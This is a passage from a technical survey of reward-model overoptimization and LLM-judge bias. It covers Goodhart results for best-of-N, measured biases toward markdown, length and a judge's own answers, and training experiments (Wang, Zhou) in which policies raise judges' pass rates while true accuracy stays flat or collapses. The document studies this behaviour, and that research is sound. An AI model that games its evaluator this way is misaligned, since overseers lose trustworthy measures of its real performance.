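*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for keeping only answers that score above a threshold. It covers errors that are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning that the upper tail of their distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than quality's, and a mild regularity condition holds, the average quality of the kept answers returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. The share of the score gain that comes from quality goes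 to zero. If the error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

A judge with a bounded scale, such as 1 to 10, can't make unbounded errors, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But one rare, large error is enough to cause trouble. In an invented example, one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the judge add 10 points regardless of quality. Everything else follows the equal-variance model.

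| N | Score, normal error only | Quality, normal error only | Score, with rare flaw | Quality, with rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.10 | 13.5 | 1.77 |

At N = 16, the pool rarely contains a flawed answer. At N = 1,000, there is a 63% chance that it contains at least one, and a flawed answer nearly always wins. Quality recovers at N = 100,000 because the pool then holds about 100 flawed answers, and the judge can pick a good one among them. Quality would not recover if the error were truly heavy-tailed, because larger pools would keep producing larger errors.

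To check whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score random text and text from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores, but using what they found would have moved the policy about 13 nats for a negligible gain. These results suggest light tails in those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text and they tested no prompted LLM judges.

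According to this finding, light-tailed, independent error shouldn't cause overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the error is light-tailed but not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all of the highest scores go to answers in this middle range that received large positive errors. The quality of these answers is at most one standard deviation above average.

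### How far selection moves a policy

The formula given earlier for the divergence of best-of-N assumes that no two answers are the same and no two scores tie. Give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single draw has a uniform rank, while the best of N has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

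For N = 16 this is 1.83 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the most best-of-N can do is always return the better one. That gives a KL divergence from the original model of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The bound is close when each answer is so improbable that the N samples are unlikely to contain repeats, which is typical of long answers but often false for short ones.

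Beirami and colleagues also showed that, by the score used for selection, best-of-N can beat a single answer from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. A fresh answer is equally likely to take any place among the N + 1, so it comes first with probability 1/(N + 1). If one judge both selects the best of 16 and grades it against a single draw, the judged win rate will be 16/17, or 94%, whether the judge is perfect or its fixed scores have nothing to do with quality. The true win rate would be 94% with the perfect judge, about 83% in the equal-variance model and 50% with the useless judge.

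A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose training raises the frequency of a one-in-a-million answer to 1%, a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If the judge overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10, while average quality may not change at all. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so a KL penalty can't rule out this failure.

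### Gao's curves and later revisions

Gao and colleagues' experiment from 2022 gave the field its standard picture of overoptimization. They used models from the GPT-3 family, a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

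The coefficient α sets the early gain in gold score per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks, with different values for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about N = 150. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues didn't expect it to hold for very small d.

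β was smaller for larger proxies, so the decline was gentler. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions also held when they checked them up to N = 60,000. But the coefficients come from fitting gold scores. They also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might break down for policies that can.

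Later work has supported the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula fit well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fit about equally well, so those data don't favor either formula. The "gold" measure was itself a win rate judged by GPT-4, which has its own biases.

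Aouad and colleagues' limit on the achievable gain also explains the early rise. If quality is normal with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K). For best-of-16, this limit is 1.92σ, not far above the 1.77σ gained with a perfect judge. The part of the limit that comes from the proxy's training data grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Based on that part alone, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

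The rule fit experiments over that range well, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theory bounds the possible gain but doesn't describe how quality falls afterward. M also has no obvious value for an LLM judge that a developer has only prompted.

Not every faulty score produces a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues that also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm to selection, because the ranking doesn't change. The harm depends on which answers the judge overrates and whether the optimizer can reach them.

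### The gap under pass-or-fail judging

Many judges used in training only accept or reject, which makes the bookkeeping exact. Let a be the policy's accuracy and FNR the judge's false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge's overall acceptance rate is the same kind of mixture as the observed win rate in the earlier correction:

$$p = a(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

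Subtracting a from both sides gives the identity that Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses to measure exploitation:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR} \le 1-a$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, right or wrong, so it can't exceed the policy's error rate. That limit is 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. In Zhou's main training run, the gap reached 74 points out of a possible 79.

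With paired verdicts, a is the true win rate, so when a is 50%, the judged win rate can be up to 50 points too high.

Selection can take a policy up to this ceiling. The judge from the earlier table of counts accepts 80% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones. When a third of the answers are correct, its acceptance rate is 45%, which is 11 points above accuracy. If the policy instead generates 16 answers to each question and returns one that the judge accepts, and these rates hold for every question, the acceptance rate rises to nearly 100% and accuracy rises 27 points to 60%. Generating 1,000 answers per question would still leave accuracy at 60%, because a pass-or-fail judge can't rank the answers it accepts.

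The odds of a correct answer vary between real questions. On a hard question, all 16 answers may be wrong, and selection returns whichever wrong answer the judge accepts. When Zhou selected among 16 programs per problem, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share passing the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

The identity can't forecast anything because it assumes almost nothing beyond a reliable gold measure. It holds at every training step, whatever the judge's error rates are at that step. The ceiling rises if training makes the policy less accurate.

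All of these models fall short in predicting when quality will peak. In the example with a one-in-1,000 flaw, quality peaks near N = 130. If the flaw occurs once in 100,000 answers, the peak moves to about N = 7,000. A pilot sample of 100 answers would probably contain neither flaw, so a developer couldn't tell the two cases apart in advance. Training makes prediction harder because each accepted flaw makes the next one more likely, and the original frequency soon stops applying. A forecast would need at least the flaw's exposure (how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it) and an estimate of how quickly training raises that exposure.

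## Judge biases measured on fixed answers

The damage a flaw can do depends partly on how readily the judge accepts it. Researchers can measure this before any agent optimizes against the judge. They give the judge two answers that differ in one feature, such as length, and record which one it prefers.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a study in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, ran tests of this kind on five judges from four companies. The study compared a plain judging prompt with eight corrections. To measure each bias, Soumik used 50 pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie, and computed

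$$b = P(\text{prefers the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the other})$$

If ties count as half a win, a system with the feature will get a judged win rate of ½ + b/2 against an equally good system without it, where b is the judge's bias. A bias of 0.76 therefore raises the win rate from 50% to 88%.

| Judge, with the plain prompt | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
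| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias, the preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04 for every judge. Soumik collected the verdicts between April and June 2025, so the judges are now old models.

### Formatting

In the formatting test, Soumik showed each judge the same content in markdown (headers, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. Soumik ran every pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result.

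A preference for markdown isn't a bias if markdown is easier to read. To check whether it is, Soumik and a volunteer each picked the version they would rather read in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 53%. This is decent evidence that the four judges are biased, but there were only two readers, one of them designed the study, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

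The bias also depends on the topic. On math questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred markdown every time. On creative writing, their biases were 0.25 and zero, respectively, and GPT-4o leaned toward prose by 0.45. Each figure comes from only ten questions, but the pattern makes sense because a list of steps helps a reader follow a calculation but not a short story. Some of the 0.76 may therefore be a reasonable preference that the judge applies too widely.

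### Length

For the length test, a model expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add detail but no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Soumik concludes that the direction of length bias varies between model families.

The data support that conclusion only weakly. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval around a score near zero can be as wide as ±0.28, so Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no preference. Only the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero even with an interval that wide. The manipulation also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer is the original.

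A second test cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version in each pair was more complete. Each of the five judges preferred the longer version in at least 88% of pairs, which suggests that a judge that favors padding can still penalize missing content.

More recent judges also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote which. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer. The study did not hold content fixed, though, and longer clinical answers may cover more of what a physician needs.

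### Position

Soumik measured position bias by putting the same answer in both slots. This test is easy to pass because a judge that notices the match can declare a tie.

The same judges were less consistent on pairs of different answers from MT-Bench. One of the corrections is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This rule raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because verdicts changed with the order. Soumik calls this position sensitivity and distinguishes it from a constant preference for one slot.

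Other studies found larger order effects in current models. Soumik cites Bellibatlu's *JudgeSense* (2026), which found that eight of nine judges tended to choose the first answer on pairwise tasks regardless of content. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that swapping the order of research proposals moved models' stated preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. These findings are compatible with Soumik's near-zero scores if order matters mainly when the judge has to choose between different answers and can't easily tell which is better. Optimization produces many such close pairs.

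### Holding length and style fixed with a regression

Instead of changing the judge, an evaluator can correct the win rate afterward. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, the log-odds that a system beats the baseline on instruction x are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = \theta + \varphi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x$$

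θ is the system's general advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function keeps a few extremely long answers from dominating the fit. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, and for the system doing better or worse on difficult ones. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets ΔL to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all the instructions.

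A hypothetical system that is no better than the baseline has θ = 0. If its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ = 0.8, then, ignoring difficulty, its log-odds of winning are 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, which gives a raw win rate of 65%. Setting ΔL to zero returns the win rate to 50%.

Arena-Hard's style control does the same thing for several features at once. It adds them to the Bradley–Terry model:

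$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \delta_k\,\frac{a_k-b_k}{a_k+b_k}$$

For each feature (tokens, headers, bold phrases and list items), a and b are the counts in answers A and B. If A has 12 list items and B has 4, the list term is (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5. The coefficient δ measures how much the judge rewards each feature, and the adjusted ratings use only the β values.

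Both corrections rely on the answers systems happened to write, so neither can separate a bias from a benefit. If a system writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, the regression may attribute part of that coverage to length and remove it from the score. For example, the judges were right to prefer the full versions of Soumik's cut-down answers, but a length correction would remove much of that preference as an artifact. The adjusted score estimates how the system would do if its answers were the same length as the baseline's and otherwise unchanged, which may not be possible for a thorough answer. If one system's answers are always longer, there are also no equal-length comparisons to check the estimate against.

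The length-control regression adjusts only for the variables it includes, so a confident tone, invented citations and a resemblance to the judge's own writing still affect the score. In 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reported top win rates, even with length control, for a system that returned the same irrelevant output to every question.

### Self-preference

When a judge prefers an answer that its own model wrote, it may be biased, or the answer may be better. Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers can't show which is true. In Ansari and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, because its answers were the weakest of the eight.

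One way around this is to compare only answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 instructions from 20 models. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and pairs within 0.25 points counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it picked its own answer both times. Yang and colleagues took the rate of these votes and subtracted how often the same judge picked a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

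Self-preference ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to zero. Seven failed a basic competence test, choosing the better answer less than 80% of the time when the quality scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Of the 13 that passed, six favored themselves, four favored others, and three were roughly neutral, so better models weren't reliably fairer.

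The baseline can't remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. If each pair counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, the judge scores one hit when its verdict stays the same after the swap and none when it changes. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs with a stable verdict, whatever the judge's taste. Subtracting it corrects for unstable verdicts, but a judge that favors and writes long answers will still show a positive self-preference even if the writer's identity doesn't affect its verdicts.

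The definition of "equal" also depends on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which correlated at only 0.66. On a sample that Yang and colleagues deliberately made difficult, three human experts agreed with the resulting classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but some of the measured bias could still be a real difference in quality.

Ansari and colleagues instead keep the answer fixed and change the judge. For each answer, they take the average rank given by the seven outside judges and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5's gap was 0.97, which was close to the maximum possible because the other judges already ranked its answers about second.

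Revealing the writers' names reduced the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Removing the list of grading criteria barely changed it. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text rather than to the name.

This method controls for the quality of the answers but not for differences in the judges' standards. Suppose one model favors clinical answers that state their uncertainty, and writes its own that way. It will rank its own answers higher than the panel does, and its ranking may be correct. Checking that requires an outside standard, and Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished their physician review when they published.

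The choice of measure can reverse the result. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a judge gives all answers low scores but still ranks its own first.

Some researchers use known correct answers or trusted "gold" judgments to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies open-ended tasks and, according to Yang and colleagues, uses gold judgments in this way. Gold judgments on such tasks are less certain than the answer to a math problem. These methods have not yet produced a general rule about whether models favor their own answers. Nine of Yang's 20 models favored others' answers, while all eight of Ansari's favored their own, and the two studies used different models, tasks and definitions.

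### Related models

Many evaluators avoid using a model to judge itself but accept a judge from the same company. Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that this helps very little. Judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, but self-preference and family preference can be roughly separated.

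If the averages weight the judges equally, a sibling ranked a model's answer almost as favorably as the model itself did. Let a be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let b be how many places higher its sibling ranks that same answer. The self-preference measure compares the model with seven other judges, one of which is a sibling, so a − b/7 = 1.22. The family average gives (a + b)/2 = 1.27. Solving these gives a ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ 1.2.

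Evidence from judges of images and text points in the same direction but is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive preference in 9 of 12 cross-model comparisons among Qwen-based models. If the comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least nine would be positive about 7% of the time.

### What better prompts correct

Soumik's strongest correction had the judge reason step by step, score five criteria, and see each pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the pair counted as a tie. The table compares this correction with the plain prompt on 400 MT-Bench pairs that people had also judged.

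| Judge | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement, combined prompt | Length bias, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.32 |

The gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study couldn't reliably detect changes smaller than 4 or 5 points. Some of Flash's gain may come from calling more ties, since people called a tie on 24% of these pairs and Flash went from 4% to 16%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of ties rose by the same amount, and its agreement with people didn't improve.

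Some biases grew despite higher agreement. With the combined prompt, the preference for longer answers increased in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude switched from favoring shorter answers to favoring longer ones. Claude's preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone was more effective against formatting bias, lowering the markdown preference to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

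The best correction also depends on the material. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. On 200 of these pairs, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, but the combined prompt lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Judging in both orders, with no other change, made all five judges less accurate, by 1.5 to 11 points. LLMBar has no true ties, so every tie this produces is an error.

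To counter self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in four models that strongly favored their own answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### When the judge can't tell which answer is better

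A judge can also fail because the task is too hard for it. TASTE tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

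Other researchers' scores matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The models matched them about 41% to 60% of the time, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, did better than chance, and just narrowly. With so few pairs, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so their ranking is unreliable. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents.

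If a judge is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is better, its J from the earlier correction is 0.2. A true gain of 10 points in a system's research proposals would then show up as a gain of 2. Adjusting for length or formatting wouldn't restore the other 8 points.

Low competence is only part of the explanation. Besides the sensitivity to order, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite the rubric's instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, so most of its shortfall comes from a small part of the benchmark. But every accuracy figure averages over both orders, which cancels any constant preference for one slot, and most models still did no better than guessing.

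TASTE's labels also have limits. Researchers initially had about six minutes per proposal, and before discussion they agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. TASTE measures agreement with confident expert opinion, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work.

### Acceptance and discovery

All of these tests use answers chosen in advance, so they measure which flaws a judge accepts but not which ones a policy will find. A flaw that no researcher thought to test can spread quickly once the judge rewards it. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers has the same limitation, and it would take training experiments to show whether that accuracy predicts exploitation.

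Even a large known bias can raise the win rate only so far. A policy that switches to markdown could reach a win rate of about 88% against an equally good baseline written in prose, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Once every answer is in markdown, the switch can't raise the win rate further. If the win rate keeps climbing while quality stays the same, the policy is exploiting some other error, which the markdown test can't identify.

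## Training experiments with checkable answers

Researchers train a policy on a judge's verdicts, keeping the answer key out of training, to find out whether the policy will discover the judge's mistakes. A program checks the policy's answers against the key at regular intervals. Grade-school math suits this method because each problem has one final number, which makes the gold measure very easy to compute.

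### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang ran the most systematic experiment of this kind, which includes the run with the 3-billion-parameter judge described earlier. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained both on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They then solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang paired these policies with eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for 12 pairings in total, and did two to four training runs for each pairing.

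The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution and answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. The reward was the judge's probability of "yes", rescaled before training to match how often such answers were correct. Training used no KL penalty.

Judges start with different false-positive rates, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy used up. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then kept it fixed. The fooled fraction is

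$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, h was (0.86 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or 0.81.

Onset is the first step at which h stays at or above a threshold for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang originally chose a threshold of 0.5 but puts more weight on 0.3, because the strongest judge leveled off just below 0.5. The table gives onset at 0.3, the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and accuracy on the held-out problems.

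| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | Onset (steps) | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
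| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

Each step used 64 answers, so onset came after roughly 800 to 3,200 graded answers, which is a small training run. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, onset came after 19 to 192 steps.

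No pairing's average accuracy ever rose by more than 0.04. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 0.035, so Wang can't rule out small gains. But each pairing's accuracy was measured 20 to 25 times, so the highest measurement is inflated by chance. The declines under the weak judges are much larger than the noise.

### What the true answers could teach

Accuracy might have stayed flat because the policies couldn't learn anything in 150 steps. To check this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, using two runs per policy and 500 held-out problems. The larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller one gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of improvement when trained with the judges can't be attributed to them.

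The larger policy improved more when trained on the true answers than when trained on the judges' verdicts. This comparison is fairly uncertain because it rests on two runs, and the interval includes gains as small as the best one from training on verdicts.

Accuracy looked better during training than on the held-out test. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, and for the larger policy under the 3-billion-parameter judge it went from 0.51 to 0.74. Wang attributes this to the policies becoming more consistent without becoming better at math. During training, a policy samples each token at random according to its probabilities, whereas the held-out test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 50% of the time and scatters its other answers among many wrong ones. Greedy decoding will probably already get that problem right.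 If training raises the 50% to 80%, sampled accuracy rises but greedy accuracy stays the same. This effect is called sampling sharpening.

To test the explanation, Wang measured the sampled and greedy accuracy of the policies from step 50 on the same problems. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 0.23 and its greedy accuracy by 0.035, which was within the noise. The smaller policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 0.13 and its greedy accuracy by 0.004. Two other pairings with rising training accuracy gave the same result. Training on the true answers also gave this result at step 50, so sharpening is not a sign of judge exploitation.

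When Wang remeasured the starting policies for this check, they scored 0.31 and 0.58, slightly below the original 0.33 and 0.61. Wang never found out why, but using the original scores doesn't change the conclusion. Sharpening is a real but limited improvement, since it would also benefit someone who deploys a model with random sampling. In 33 of the 42 judge-trained runs, onset came before training accuracy peaked, so stopping at onset would have given up some of that improvement.

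### Ordinary wrong answers

The policies had not found a phrase that reliably triggered a "yes" from the judges. At step 57 of one run, the larger policy answered a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It worked out each child's number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge, the strongest in the experiment, scored this answer 0.82.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong. In 127 the first error was a bad plan, such as a missing step, and in 54 it was an arithmetic slip. In another 28 the policy had misread the problem. Wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't in 11 of the pairings and about equally long in the other, so the length bias measured on fixed answers doesn't explain the result. (A few of the answers were actually right. In a separate check of 300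 accepted answers, the program had misread 17 correct ones, mostly from the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter judge. Fixing this lowers that pairing's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37.)

The score of 0.82 also shows a limit of setting a judge's probabilities once, before training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be correct, even as the policy changes.

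### Self-play with reasoning switched off

Wang used a separate model as the judge, whereas Zhou had one model both answer and judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, then judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same question. The preferred answer was one the model had accepted. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20.

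Zhou got these numbers with the model's reasoning turned off and its replies restricted to a fixed format with a final answer and a short trace. Zhou suppressed the reasoning to see what happens when most answers are wrong, so the accuracy of 0.20 does not show how Qwen3-4B performs in normal use. Models from the same family solved 76 to 88% of such problems when they could reason first.

The restriction also limited what the model could learn from any reward. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by only 0.03. The judge's pass rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which is good evidence that the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts and not from DPO alone.

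With reasoning turned on, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller, at 0.09 for a policy that started at 84% accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the policy started at 89% and the judge was slightly too strict. The judge was still unreliable in the math run with reasoning, where it accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play. The gap was small because it can't exceed the policy's error rate, and the policy gave few wrong answers. That run had only one seed (a single random starting point).

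Exploitation did not always occur, even when there was ample opportunity for it. Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma 3 12B, using five seeds. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two, so a developer who had run only one of those would have thought the method was safe.

### Do the errors fool other judges?

A policy might learn the quirks of one judge, which grading with a second judge would reveal. Zhou tested this by having other models grade the same answers from before and after the first round of self-play. The last two columns give Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

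| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | J, before | J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original model) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |

All four judges became nearly useless on the new answers, although none of them had changed. The Llama judge failed somewhat differently from the others. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 9 points, and much of its loss in J came from accepting fewer correct answers. Its true-positive rate, which is J plus the false-positive rate, fell from 75% to 65%.

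Using a judge from a different model family during training didn't prevent exploitation either. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the judge's pass rate ended up 40 points above the policy's accuracy.

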